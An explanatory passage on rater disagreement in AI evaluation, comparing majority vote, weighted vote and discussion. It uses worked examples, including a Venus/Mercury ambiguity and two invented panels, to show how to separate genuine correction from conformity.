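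Some disagreements last because the question is unclear. Suppose a developer asks which planet is nearest to Earth and leaves out "on average over time". One rater answers Venus, which makes the closest approach, while another answers Mercury, which is closest on average. Both are right under their own reading of the question, so clarifying it would help more than further discussion of astronomy. *Judgment Sieve* treats this kind of ambiguity separately from disagreement between people who understand the task in the same way.

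Other disagreements, such as whether a joke is insulting, reflect different values or experiences. A developer who removes annotators for disagreeing with the majority in such cases also removes their point of view. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) recommends checking instead whether annotators give the same answer when they label an item again. If an annotator keeps changing her answer, she may be careless or the item may be ambiguous, while two annotators who each repeat different answers probably disagree. On factual questions, an annotator can still give the same wrong answer each time.

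### How to tell correction from conformity

The most suitable procedure depends on what the evaluators know and on whether they make the same mistakes.

| Procedure | Should help when | Likely to fail when |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Evaluators are usually right and make different mistakes | Most of them share a misconception |
| Weighted vote | Confidence or past results show who is more accurate on this kind of question | People with the misconception are the most confident |
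| Discussion | Members know different things and can check each other's claims | Everyone has the same information, or the group has to agree |

Voting first and discussing only the items on which the panel splits may save time, but it can miss misconceptions that the raters share. If 85 per cent of raters hold a misconception, three independent raters will all give the same wrong answer 61 per cent of the time, and the panel will not discuss it. A model output that contradicts the raters could prompt that discussion, provided the panel treats a unanimous rejection as something to check.

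To find out whether a discussion corrected mistakes, a researcher needs each person's answer, confidence and reasons from before and after the discussion. Average accuracy can improve even when nobody has learned anything about the question. If three raters are each right 60 per cent of the time, and the odd one out always switches to the majority answer, each rater's final answer will be right 64.8 per cent of the time. A fair test therefore compares the final answers with a majority vote on the first answers, rather than with the average rater's first answer.

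The researcher should also compare how often minorities give in when they are right with how often they give in when they are wrong. In this invented example, each panel has 100 items on which one member disagrees with the other two.

| | Wrong minority gives in | Right minority gives in | Net gain in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 10 |
| Panel B | 12 of 60 | 2 of 40 | 10 |

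Both panels gain ten right answers. In Panel A, the minority gives in half the time whether it is right or wrong, which suggests conformity. In Panel B, a wrong minority gives in four times as often as a right one, so the panel's members seem to be responding to the arguments. This comparison requires items with known answers, so a developer would have to mix some into the ordinary work.

The minority's reasons are worth keeping even when the majority prevails. If a rater writes "the question asks for the average distance", a colleague can check that later without repeating the discussion. If she changes her answer, she should record what convinced her, because a new calculation would suggest correction, while "the others were sure" would suggest conformity. If a benchmark's answer key later turns out to be wrong, its authors could use these notes to find other questions where a rater saw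 a problem but dropped the objection.
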